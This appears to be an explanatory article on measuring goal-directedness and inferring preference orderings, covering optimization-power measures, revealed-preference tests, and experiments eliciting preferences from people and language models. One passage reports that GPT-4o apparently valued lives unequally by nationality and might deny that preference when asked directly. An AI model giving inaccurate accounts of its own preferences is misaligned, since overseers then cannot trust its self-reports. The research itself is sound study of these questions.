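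One reader questioned that aim with the example of someone who wants to maximize income. That person might earn more from a menial job than from robbing someone and getting away with it, but the robbery could still take more optimization power. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel agreed that measuring difficulty was reasonable, but replied that the opposite intuition is that only useful optimization deserves credit.

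### Garrabrant's proposal

Scott Garrabrant, who works on agent foundations, suggested giving up the rule for mixtures. His measure starts from how much an action disturbs the world, regardless of any goal. It then finds the lottery that differs least from the baseline among those with at least as high an expected utility as the one the agent achieved. The score is the size of that difference. If expected utility falls, the score is negative, and its size is the smallest disturbance that would bring expected utility back to the baseline level.

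The measure of difference between a baseline p and another lottery r is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum over all outcomes X of p(X) × log₂(p(X)/r(X)).

An agent scores zero if its changes to the world produce a result that is only as good as the baseline, as when it moves probability from B to C and changes nothing else. The proposal meets the other five conditions except in some extreme cases, such as total indifference.

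It gives very different numbers from Yudkowsky's for the tidying robot. With a baseline chance of 1/2,048 for a tidy room, the scores are:

| Robot's chance of success | Yudkowsky's average | Garrabrant's score |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10.89 bits | 6.63 bits |
| 99.9% | 10.99 bits | 9.95 bits |
| 100% | 11 bits | infinite |

Making the robot more reliable barely affects the first score but raises the second without limit. An engineer might welcome this, because each cut in the failure rate can be as hard to achieve as the last. But if the baseline leaves any chance of failure, the second score is infinite for guaranteed success, which is harder to use.

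### Later measures

*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) drops the ordering and measures how much an agent's internal state and action reveal about the next state of the world, relative to the total uncertainty in all three. Because the formula contains no ranking, it can't distinguish an agent that steers toward its best outcome from one that steers toward its worst. An agent that always brings about the same next state, whatever its own state and action, scores zero because the next state is never uncertain. The formula therefore doesn't measure steering in the sense of reliably producing a result.

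In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) keep the utility function but look at the agent's decisions instead of its results. They measure how well assuming that the agent pursues a goal predicts what it does. For every average utility the agent could achieve, they find the most random behavior that achieves it. They treat each of these behaviors as a model of the agent and pick the one that best predicts its actual decisions. The score is how much better this model predicts those decisions than giving every available action equal probability.

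In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves one way or the other. A mouse that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69. These figures use natural logarithms, and in bits they are 0.28 and 1. With random movement as the baseline, the two measures compare as follows:

| Chance of going toward the cheese | Average optimization power | Goal-directedness in bits |
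|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0% | 0 | 1 |

The new measure gives random behavior a score of zero. A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the highest score, because such consistent behavior is unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative for agents that do worse than random.

The measure also resolves the objection about the two buttons. A single choice between two actions can never score more than 1 bit, however large the consequences, and an agent scores zero for any goal that its decisions can't affect. The drawback is that the measure no longer reflects how much the agent changes the world.

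Multiplying the utilities by a constant, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the score. But the ordering alone generally isn't enough to calculate it, because with three or more possible results, the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities affect which behavior the models predict. Ties in the ordering still limit the score. If an agent has four actions and two tie for best, the model of a perfect agent splits its prediction evenly between those two. An agent that always takes one of them pursues the goal perfectly but scores 1 bit, whereas it would score 2 bits if there were a single best action and it always took it.

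## How can an ordering be inferred from behaviour?

An observer needs to know an agent's ordering to predict where the agent will end up or to score its steering, and usually has to infer that ordering from what the agent does. Economists call an ordering recovered from choices a revealed preference. If someone takes tea when coffee is also available, economists infer that she ranks tea at least as high as coffee.

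### When choices fit a weak order

Suppose an observer offers an agent several menus of outcomes and learns, for each menu, every outcome that the agent would accept. An agent with a weak order accepts the outcomes in the highest class on the menu and rejects the rest. Two agents respond to three menus as follows:

| Menu | Anna accepts | Ben accepts |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | B | B |
| B, C | B and C | B and C |
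| A, C | C | A |

Anna's choices fit the ordering A < B ~ C. Ben's choices don't fit any weak order. He accepts A when he could have C, and C when he could have B, so by transitivity a weak order would have to rank A at least as high as B. But he rejects A when he could have B, so it would also have to rank B above A.

The economist Marcel Richter proved in 1966 that choices fit a weak order if and only if they satisfy a condition called congruence. Say that a chain leads from X to Y if the agent accepts X from a menu containing Y, or accepts X from a menu containing some Z from which a chain leads to Y. Congruence requires that if a chain leads from X to Y, and the agent accepts Y from a menu that also contains X, then it accepts X from that menu too.

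Every weak order satisfies congruence, because a chain from X to Y means that X ≥ Y. With finitely many outcomes, we can also go the other way and build an ordering from any choices that satisfy it:

1. Rank X at least as high as Y whenever a chain leads from X to Y. This ranking is transitive, because two chains that meet form a longer chain.
2. If the chains leave some outcomes uncompared, fill in the missing comparisons without changing any strict preference. This is always possible.
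3. A chain leads from each accepted outcome to everything else on its menu, so nothing on the menu ranks higher. If the agent accepts X and rejects Y, no chain can lead back from Y to X, since congruence would then make the agent accept Y. So X ranks strictly above Y, and the agent accepts exactly the best outcomes on each menu.

Different ways of filling in the missing comparisons give different orderings. Anna never had a chance to choose D, for example, so her choices fit an ordering with D anywhere in it.

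In a shop, an observer sees what a customer buys but not what else she would have accepted. The economist Sydney Afriat dealt with this in 1967 by assuming that more of a good is always better. If a customer buys one basket when another would have cost no more, she ranks the one she bought at least as high. If the other would have cost less, she ranks the one she bought strictly higher, because she could have bought the cheaper basket and added something to it. By Afriat's theorem, some increasing utility function explains a finite set of purchases if and only if no cycle of these comparisons contains a strict one.

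Suppose apples cost $1 and pears $2 on Monday, and the prices are swapped on Tuesday. A customer buys 2 apples and 4 pears on Monday, and 4 apples and 2 pears on Tuesday, spending $10 each day. On either day, the other day's basket would have cost her only $8. She therefore ranks each basket strictly above the other, and no utility function fits. If she had bought the two baskets on the opposite days, her purchases would have passed the test, because she would have spent $8 each day and the other basket would have cost $10.

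Afriat also proposed a way to measure how inconsistent a customer's purchases are. We shrink the budgets used in the comparisons until the contradiction disappears. In the example, this happens when we multiply the budgets by 0.8, so the customer scores 0.8. Someone whose purchases never conflict scores 1.

### What one choice leaves open

An agent that takes B instead of C may prefer B, or may rank the two equally and have picked B arbitrarily. An observer can help to tell these apart by adding a small benefit to C, such as one cent, and offering the choice again. If the agent ranks B and C equally and cares about the cent, it will switch to C plus the cent. If it cares about the cent but still takes B, it wasn't indifferent, provided that its preferences form a weak order.

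A switch is less conclusive, because the agent may have preferred B by less than a cent's worth. The observer can try smaller and smaller benefits, and each switch puts a tighter limit on the gap between B and C, but no finite number of tests can prove that the gap is zero.

Repeating the choice also gives some information. If the agent takes B about half the time, it may be indifferent, or it may have a slight preference and often make mistakes. If it nearly always takes B, it may prefer B or, like the shopper with the milk cartons, just have a habit. Swapping the cartons would show whether her choice depends on their position.

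### Separating goals from beliefs and ability

If the friend driving to the airport ends up at the harbor, an observer can infer his ordering from the trip only by knowing what he believed and how well he can act on his beliefs.

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out that the same choice can fit different preferences when beliefs differ. Suppose a doctor decides that a patient is ill. If she thought the probability of illness was 20%, her choice implies that she considers a missed illness at least four times as bad as a false alarm. If she thought it was 60%, her choice implies only that she considers a missed illness at least two-thirds as bad.

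Yamin and colleagues therefore asked language models separately for a probability and for a decision to diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer. They used four medical tasks concerning heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. The researchers used the answers to estimate how each model weighed missed illnesses, false alarms and deferrals. The models were fairly consistent, but all of them had trouble describing the weights that best explained their decisions and adopting different weights when prompted to.

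This method treats the probability a model reports as its belief, although reporting a number is also behavior. Asking in other ways did not change the results much. Different choices can reveal different parts of an agent's preferences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) adapts fifteen choice tasks for language models and combines them, because no single task identifies every preference in the paper's model.

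Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an agent's preferences can't be inferred from its behaviour without further assumptions. They divide an agent into a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's skill, mistakes and biases. Any reward function fits any behaviour, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is. This holds even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

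One might hope to rule out such explanations because they are contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. They show that three odd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. Applied to the driver, these are:

- He wants nothing, and driving this way is just what he does.
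- At each intersection, he wants to make exactly the turn he makes.
- At each intersection, he hates the turn he makes more than any other, and he always does what he hates most.

Any explanation that fits the behavior pairs a planner with a reward function, and running the planner on the reward function reproduces the behavior. A program for the behavior therefore need be only slightly longer than the simplest explanation. Each odd explanation adds only a few lines of code to such a program, so it is also close to the minimum length. The argument assumes a programming language in which these extra steps are short.

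A similar trick reverses both the goal and the quality of planning in any sensible explanation. A driver who wants to reach the airport and plans well behaves exactly like one who wants to avoid it and plans as badly as possible. The program needed to describe the second driver is only slightly longer than the one for the first.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is much more complex than the odd ones. For example, people offer more for goods after thinking of a high number, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what people want would have to specify the size of every such bias. The conjecture is plausible, but they support it with examples rather than a proof.

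"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that an observer also needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about what agents tend to want or what counts as a mistake. People often agree about each other's wishes and errors, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

The result matters most to someone who wants to give the agent what it wants. If she believes the driver hates the airport, she will help him stay away from it. The result matters less to an observer who only wants to know where he will end up, because all the explanations that fit his behaviour lead to the same prediction as long as his planning stays the same. If his planning changes, the predictions can differ. For example, if someone teaches the driver to plan better, he should reach the airport sooner if he wants to go there, and start missing it if he doesn't.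 But to use this as a test, the observer has to assume that the lessons improved his planning.

### Orderings that fit any behavior

Some orderings fit any behavior, even if we assume the agent plans perfectly. For example, an agent that ranks all outcomes equally can do anything without making a mistake. In their 2000 work on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behavior, the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell noted that a reward of zero everywhere makes every course of action optimal.

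An ordering over histories can also fit any behaviour, because we can put the history that actually happened in the top class and all others below it. The AI researcher Rohin Shah used this point in 2018 to argue that a system doesn't necessarily pursue goals in the usual sense just because we can describe it as maximizing expected utility. For example, a robot that only twitches maximizes a utility function that gives 1 to that exact series of twitches and 0 to everything else.

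Richter's test rules out total indifference as soon as the agent rejects something, because the observer learns everything the agent would accept. Afriat's test rules it out by assuming that more is better. Neither test can rule out the made-up ordering over histories if every choice counts as a different outcome, as with the Tuesday and Wednesday dinners.

### A goal must shorten the description

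In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky imagines that someone flips a coin thirty times and gets a random-looking string of heads and tails. He asks how we know that no mind wanted exactly that string. His answer is that a message describing what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten our description of what happens by more than the message's own length.

Reporting the results of 30 coin flips takes 30 bits. If we say instead that a powerful mind wanted this string of results, we don't have to report the flips, but specifying the string also takes 30 bits. Saying that such a mind exists takes a few more bits, so the second description is longer than the first.

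Suppose an observer records where a car ends up on twenty trips, with 1,024 equally likely destinations for each trip. Each destination takes 10 bits to report, so all twenty take 200. If every trip ends at the airport, she can name the airport once, which takes 10 bits, and the twenty destinations follow. This saves 190 bits, minus the few needed to state that the driver reliably steers toward one place.

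The driver doesn't have to succeed every time. Suppose he reaches the airport on only 18 of the 20 trips, and the observer uses a code that expects him to succeed 90% of the time and, when he fails, treats the other 1,023 places as equally likely. Each success takes 0.15 bits to encode and each failure 13.3, or about 29 bits for all 20 trips. Naming the airport takes another 10 bits, bringing the total to about 39. This still saves about 160 bits, before subtracting the bits needed to state the driver's reliability.

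The test rejects both kinds of ordering that can fit any behaviour. Total indifference rules nothing out, so it doesn't shorten the description of the trips. An ordering that puts the actual history on top takes as long to state as the history, so it doesn't shorten the description either.

An observer who starts out knowing neither what an agent wants nor how capable it is has to learn both from the same evidence. Yudkowsky argued that some of the evidence is used up in inferring these, so the inference is useful only if it helps predict the rest. If the agent is a driver, the first trip suggests a destination, the next few show how reliably the driver reaches it, and later trips can test predictions based on both.

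A short description doesn't have to mention goals, though. Yudkowsky noted that if a coin always lands heads, we can say so without adding that it wants to. Similarly, "the car always ends up at the airport" is as short as "the driver wants to reach the airport". Yudkowsky thought that describing a system by its goals is more useful when we can disturb it so much that we can't predict its intermediate steps, but can still predict a narrow final result. For example, an observer might close a road and find that the car still reaches the airport.

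An ordering with several classes can also predict what an agent will do when the best outcome is unavailable. If the driver wants his passenger to leave town and ranks the train station just below the airport, he will go to the station when the airport is closed. Someone who knows only that the car always ends up at the airport has no reason to expect this.

Yudkowsky also said that whether to talk about goals depends on the observer. A mind powerful enough to model a human brain like the moving parts of a machine might not need to mention what the person wants.

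Armstrong and Mindermann's result limits how much the test can establish. The test rules out the mind that wanted the coin's string, but it can't rule out the driver who hates the airport and plans backward, because describing him takes only slightly longer. The observer can conclude that the trips have a target, but she needs an assumption about how well the driver plans before she can conclude that reaching it would satisfy him.

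### Do people choose transitively?

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky designed five gambles to produce a cycle in people's preferences. The first offered a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00. Each of the next four raised the chance by 1/24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents, so the last offered an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. He expected people to ignore the small difference in chance between neighboring gambles and choose the bigger prize. The difference in chance between the first and last gambles is much larger, so he expected people to prefer the last.

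Tversky held a preliminary session with 18 students and continued with eight who seemed likely to show the circular pattern of choices he had predicted. He offered each of them every pair of gambles 20 times, and most of the eight showed the pattern. Because he selected them for it, the experiment shows that the pattern can occur but not how common it is.

Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued in 2011 that even a circular pattern in repeated choices doesn't establish that anyone's preferences are intransitive. A person may have a transitive ordering at every moment, but not always the same one. Suppose her ordering from best to worst is XYZ a third of the time, YZX a third of the time, and ZXY a third of the time. She will choose X over Y two-thirds of the time, and will choose Y over Z and Z over X equally often.

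Behaviour can still rule out this explanation. A strict ordering can't put X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X all at once. It can satisfy at most two of these, so the three frequencies can't add up to more than 2. In the example they add up to exactly 2. Someone who made each of these choices 80% of the time would reach 2.4, which no mixture of strict orderings can produce.

Regenwetter and his colleagues re-examined data from Tversky's study and more than 20 other studies of people and animals. They found that many of the data sets fitted mixtures of transitive orderings. This weakens the evidence that people are intransitive, but it doesn't let an observer infer a single ordering. If a person's ordering changes from one choice to the next, the observer can predict only how often the person will choose each option.

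In 2014, Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman used Afriat's test on a much broader group, 1,182 members of a Dutch household panel. Each participant faced 25 problems, and in each one divided a budget between two accounts. Participants knew that only one account would pay out and that both were equally likely to be the one. The price of putting money into each account varied from problem to problem.

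The average score was about 0.88, so a typical participant's budgets had to shrink by about 12% before her choices fitted a utility function. Scores varied widely, and participants whose scores were one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more household wealth. The researchers took this as evidence that the test measures an ability that also affects decisions outside the laboratory. But a person who consistently pursued the wrong aim would also score 1, so a high score doesn't mean that someone chose well for herself.

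### Asking language models to choose

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for orderings in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two outcomes labeled A and B, asked which it would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They asked about each pair in both orders, usually ten times per order. Because there were 124,750 possible pairs, they used an algorithm to pick the most informative ones.

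The statistical model gives each outcome an average utility and a spread. The probability that the language model chooses X over Y depends on the difference between the two averages, divided by the combined spread. The averages provide the ordering, and the spreads account for inconsistent answers.

More capable models fitted this description better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% that random answers would produce. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time.

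The comparisons that involved quantities work like the test with the added cent. A model that valued all lives equally should choose whichever option saves more people. The researchers estimated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They noted that the model may deny this preference when asked directly. A single forced choice between one American and one Japanese life would be much weaker evidence, because a model that ranked them equally would still have to pick one.

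### Does "always A" mean indifference?

On some questions, models gave the same letter whichever outcome it stood for. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favored "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpreted this as a way to express indifference when the question forces a choice. They presented the outcomes in both orders and averaged the answers, so a model that always answers "A" counts as choosing each outcome half the time. Averaging made the estimated utilities much better at predicting answers that the researchers had held back.

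This supports treating such answers as near-ties, but a model might also repeat a letter because it is following the format of the question rather than comparing the outcomes. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) warns that averaging over both orders makes the two cases look the same. In one test, two Anthropic models answered eight questions of taste, such as which name suits a café, and one of them, Opus, had an average preference strength of only 0.03. The paper doesn't interpret this as indifference, because a fixed preference for one position could give the same result and the researchers had not checked for that on these questions.

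If a model always answers "A", an experimenter could make the outcome labeled B slightly better in a way the model is known to care about. An indifferent model should then switch to "B", while a model that ignores the outcomes should keep answering "A".

Another approach is to let models report ties. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to compare 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity. When the models could also answer that two values were equal or that it depends, between 48.2% and 100% of their answers were neutral. A forced choice would have recorded all of these answers as strict preferences.

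Of the two neutral answers, "equal" means a tie, while "it depends" may mean that the question is too vague to have an answer. For example, privacy may matter more than truthfulness in one situation and less in another, just as an outcome described only as "C or D" has no single place in the ordering.

Mahajan and colleagues also compared these stated rankings with the values that the models favored in 3,000 detailed dilemmas. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For one large Llama model, the correlation was about 0.2 when the model had to choose a side both in the questions about values and in the dilemmas. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer neutrally about the values but not in the dilemmas. When models could answer neutrally in both, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

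The rise makes sense if forced answers about weak preferences are mostly noise. The fall is harder to interpret because Mahajan and colleagues discarded neutral answers before computing the rankings. Some models gave almost only neutral answers in the dilemmas, which left little to compare. A weak order allows ties, so a method that kept neutral answers as ties might find more agreement. The researchers recommend modeling neutral answers instead of discarding them.

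### One ordering or several?

Mazeika and colleagues treat inconsistent answers as random variation around one ordering. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue that the inconsistencies have a pattern. They asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair in sets of 50 items. The models judged which of two jokes is funnier, which city has more people, which isotope has the longer half-life, and which person a runaway car should sacrifice.

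Their test checks for strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if a model usually chooses X over Y and Y over Z, it should choose X over Z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Every model violated this more than sampling noise could explain on nearly every set of questions, even when the researchers kept the wording and the order of the options fixed. In one example, gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model, usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

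A mixture of several transitive orderings often predicted new answers better than a single ordering did. The estimated number of orderings ranged from 1 to almost 5. For instance, DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, the nineteenth most populous American city, third in population in two of its orderings and forty-first in its main one. This looks more like confusion about a fact than a conflict of values. Human answers to the car dilemmas also split into three orderings. One that favored the vulnerable accounted for 59% of answers, and another that favored people of high status accounted for 26%.

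The test doesn't directly refute Mazeika and colleagues, because it assumes that the noise is equally large for every item, whereas their method gives each outcome its own spread. Suppose X, Y and Z have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and spreads of 3, 0.1 and 0.1. A model would choose Y over Z almost always but X over Z only about 75% of the time, which violates strong stochastic transitivity even though the averages give a single ordering. But unequal spreads can't explain the cycle in the car dilemmas, because the item with the higher average should win more than half the time, and averages can't form a cycle.

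Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent evidence for the separate orderings, such as signs of them inside the models. Noise that affects several items together could also produce some of the same patterns.

Researchers also disagree about whether a model's ordering stays the same in different settings. Mazeika and colleagues found that rankings barely changed when they translated the questions into other languages or placed them after long software-engineering logs. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) argues that deployment context reshapes a model's preferences.

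### Do the rankings predict what models do?

An ordering describes what an agent steers toward only if the agent acts on it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. They first estimated how seven models ranked outcomes in four areas: religions, animal species, countries and political policies. The rankings predicted 94.4% of the answers that the researchers had not used to estimate them.

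The researchers then gave each model a writing task and told it that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. The tasks were essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Each model did the same task twice, once for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other models judged which piece was better without knowing which outcome each was written for.

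| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

Across 8,400 pairs of prompts, the result for highly ranked outcomes was indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better work, since they improved when prompted to make more effort.

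One possible explanation is that the models didn't believe the sponsor would fund anything. A model could then prefer the outcome and still see no reason to work harder. The models' worse work when success would supposedly fund something harmful is some evidence against this. But the researchers chose harmful outcomes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so a learned reaction to the harmful text could also explain the drop.

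The rankings may predict some kinds of behavior better than others. Zhou and Ackerman describe earlier work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched the donations they recommended and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well the models performed tasks.

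## What if the agent cannot compare two outcomes, or its indifference is not transitive?

A language model that answers "it depends" may have a preferential gap, meaning that it neither prefers one option nor ranks the two equally. Weak orders don't allow gaps. In a single choice, a gap looks like a tie, since the agent may take either option. Slightly improving one option can distinguish them, because the improvement breaks a tie but may not close a gap.

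### The improvement test

Suppose an agent has no preference between B and C. Let B+ be B with a small addition that the agent likes, such as an extra dollar. In a weak order, B ~ C and B+ > B together imply B+ > C:

1. B+ ≥ B and B ≥ C, so B+ ≥ C by transitivity.
2. If C ≥ B+ also held, then B ≥ C ≥ B+ would give B ≥ B+, which contradicts B+ > B.
3. Hence B+ > C.

Suppose an agent has no preference between B and C. If it prefers B+ to B but not to C, and its preferences are transitive, then B and C are not tied. The agent has a gap between them, meaning that it cannot compare them.

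Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem*, gives examples of indifference and of a preferential gap. Someone choosing between two envelopes that each hold three dollar bills is indifferent, because they would prefer either envelope if it held one more bill. Someone choosing between careers as an accountant and a clown probably has a preferential gap. At some pair of salaries they have no preference, and they would still have none if either job paid a dollar more or less.

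Doubling the clown's salary might settle the choice even though adding a dollar doesn't, because a gap can be limited in size. An agent that passes the test with a dollar may therefore still have a gap too narrow for a dollar to reveal, and the observer would have to try a cent.

### Telling the two apart from choices

The test requires an outcome that the agent clearly prefers to B. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, developed a more general method that compares B and C with every other outcome. The agent is indifferent between B and C if it prefers the same outcomes to each of them and prefers each of them to the same outcomes. If it has no preference between B and C but treats them differently in some other comparison, it is indecisive.

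Ok and Tserenjigmid illustrate this with a pattern of repeated choices:

| Menu | What the agent takes |
|---|---|
| B, C | Each half the time |
| B+, C | Each half the time |
| B, B+ | Always B+ |
| B, B+, C | B+ half the time, C half the time |

No weak order fits these choices. In a weak order, the first two rows would make C tie with both B and B+, so B and B+ would tie with each other, but the agent always takes B+ over B. By Eliaz and Ok's criterion, the agent is indecisive between B and C, because it prefers B+ to B but not to C.

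Eliaz and Ok relax the usual consistency condition. Under a weak order, an agent must accept an option on the present menu if it has ever accepted that option when *any* of the options it now accepts was available. The agent in the table breaks this rule, because it accepts C and rejects B in the last row but accepts B from the menu of B and C. Eliaz and Ok require the agent to accept an option only if it has accepted that option in the presence of *every* option it now accepts, though not necessarily all on the same menu. The agent never accepts B when B+ is available, so this condition allows it to reject B in the last row.

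The result depends on which other outcomes the observer can offer. If B and C are the only two, the agent cannot treat them differently in any other comparison, so the method records a tie whatever the agent thinks. The method also records only whether the agent ever takes an option, not how often. An agent that takes B over C 99 times in 100 probably prefers B and took C by mistake, but the method counts it as having no preference.

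### How often do people fail to compare?

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, let people say that they preferred one of two gambles, were indifferent between them, or didn't know which they preferred. The payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day on a future date would be a verb. One gamble, for example, paid $2 for a verb and $14 for anything else. The researchers estimated each person's preferences from the answers, used the estimates to predict what that person would choose in a question they never saw, and paid them according to the predicted choice. People therefore had a reason to skip comparisons that would distort the estimate.

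In the main sample, 39% of people said at least once that they didn't know, but they did so in only about 3% of comparisons. Uncertainty about the chance was not the main cause. Among people who were unsure of the chance, 43% left something unranked, compared with 36% of those who were sure. When the researchers told people the chance, about the same share skipped a comparison. More complex and ambiguous gambles raised the share to 76%.

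The same people also made the comparisons without the option of skipping, and 95% of them reversed at least one strict preference they had reported when they could skip. Nielsen and Rigotti see this as hidden incompleteness, although mistakes and changing tastes would also produce reversals. The reversals were most common on the questions that other people tended to leave unranked, which supports the incompleteness interpretation.

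Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, object that this payment scheme doesn't guarantee honest answers. They asked 218 people to bet on which of two shapes was larger, with the option of letting chance pick the bet. They also asked what known chance of winning would be as good as each bet, and accepted a range as an answer. A range doesn't prove that someone can't compare, because a person with complete preferences may like to hedge. The researchers therefore attributed a combination of answers to incompleteness only if it was inconsistent with a very broad class of complete preferences, including those that favor hedging.

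People randomized between the two bets in 63% of rounds. Indifference could explain 32% of these cases and hedging another 38%, leaving 30% to be explained by incompleteness. At least once, 73% of people gave answers that no preference in the broad class allows.

In this experiment, people were about equally good at picking the larger of two squares (58% correct) and the larger of two rectangles (55%). With the squares, they valued both bets at exactly even odds (a tie) half the time and gave a range (a gap) 32% of the time. With the rectangles, ties fell to 18% and gaps rose to 54%. Squares differ only in side length, but comparing rectangles means weighing a difference in height against a difference in width. Having to weigh two features seems to make gaps more common and ties less common.

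Other experiments differ on how common incomplete preferences are. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), about half the subjects fitted a model of incomplete preferences, and neither mistakes nor intransitive indifference could explain the pattern. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) found that such models best explained 22% of subjects, in choices that involved no risk. By contrast, in an experiment with four paid tasks, *Identifying choice correspondences* found that weak orders explained 40% of the observed choices and that allowing for incomplete preferences explained no more. Letting people's choices depend on the menu raised the figure to 96%.

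### What a gap does to prediction

An agent with a weak order and full control ends in the highest class it can reach. If it cannot compare some outcomes, there may be no outcome that is at least as good as all the others. Suppose the agent can reach A, B, B+ and C. It ranks A below the rest, prefers B+ to B, and cannot compare B+ with C. The observer can predict only that the agent will end at an outcome that no other available outcome beats, here B+ or C.

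B+ and C don't form an indifference class. If a new option becomes available that is better than B+ but not comparable with C, the agent will give up B+ but may still take C. If B+ and C had been tied, the new option would have been better than both.

The result can also depend on what the agent starts with. Suppose it keeps what it has unless it is offered something better. If it starts with B and someone offers it C and then B+, it ends with B+. If it starts with C, it keeps C when offered B+. An observer therefore needs to know this agent's starting point to predict its result, whereas she could predict that the driver would reach the airport without knowing where the trip began.

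Gaps also make steering harder to measure. Suppose A, B, B+ and C are equally likely at baseline. The agent prefers B+ to B and prefers all three others to A, but it can't compare C with B or B+. Only C is at least as good as C, so reaching C scores 2 bits. B and B+ are both at least as good as B, so reaching B scores 1 bit. The measure therefore ranks C above B, although the agent doesn't. If we also count outcomes that the agent can't compare with the one it reached, B and C both score 0.42 bits, but B+ scores 1 bit, more than C. Any score in bits puts all outcomes in a single order, so it adds comparisons that the agent doesn't make.

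### Many utility functions instead of one

No single utility function can represent an agent with gaps, but a set of them can. In 1962 Robert Aumann dropped completeness from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and modeled an agent with several utility functions. The agent prefers one lottery to another if all its functions give the first a higher expected utility. If they disagree, it has a gap. Two functions are enough for the running example, with C+ as a slightly improved C:

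| Outcome | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 2 |
| B+ | 5 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 4 |
| C+ | 3 | 5 |

Both functions put B+ above B. The first also puts B+ above C, but the second doesn't, so the agent can't compare B+ and C. A much better version of B, with utilities of 7 and 5, would rank above C on both functions.

Truman Bewley, an economist, used one utility function and a set of probability distributions to model an agent that can't compare some options. Nielsen and Rigotti give the example of a person who can't choose between two insurance policies. She may not know how likely she is to fall ill, which calls for several probability distributions, or how much risk she is willing to bear, which calls for several utility functions. Nau's *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* gives axioms under which an agent has a set of pairs, each made up of a probability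 distribution and a utility function.

Stochastic dominance also requires a whole set of utility functions to agree, but that is because the observer doesn't know which one is the agent's. The agent may still have a definite preference.

An agent with gaps can prefer one lottery to another even though it would have no preference once it knew their outcomes. The philosopher Caspar Hare posed a puzzle of this kind. A fair coin determines which of two boxes gets B and which gets C, and someone then adds a dollar to the left box. The left box now holds B+ and the right one C, or the left holds C+ and the right one B. If the agent could see inside, it would have no preference between the boxes in either case. But the left box has an expected utility of 4 on both functions and the right box has 3, so the agent in the table should take the left box.

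Hare's rule, prospectism, also recommends the left box, on the grounds that the agent should judge what it can expect from each choice. *Ensemble Prospectism* (Kaivanto 2016) refines the rule by considering every coherent way to fill in the missing preferences.

### When indifference is not transitive

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce described a different problem in 1956, in which indifference is not transitive. Suppose someone prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. She is given 401 cups. The first has one cube, and each cup after it has a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so the last has five. She can't taste the difference between neighboring cups, so she is indifferent between them, but she prefers the first cup to the last.

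Luce's solution was a threshold. Every outcome has a value, but the agent prefers one outcome to another only if the difference in value exceeds a fixed amount. A ranking of this kind is a semiorder. Suppose the threshold is 1 and three outcomes X, Y and Z have values of 0, 0.6 and 1.2:

| Pair | Difference in value | Agent's response |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 0.6 | No preference |
| Y and Z | 0.6 | No preference |
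| X and Z | 1.2 | Prefers Z |

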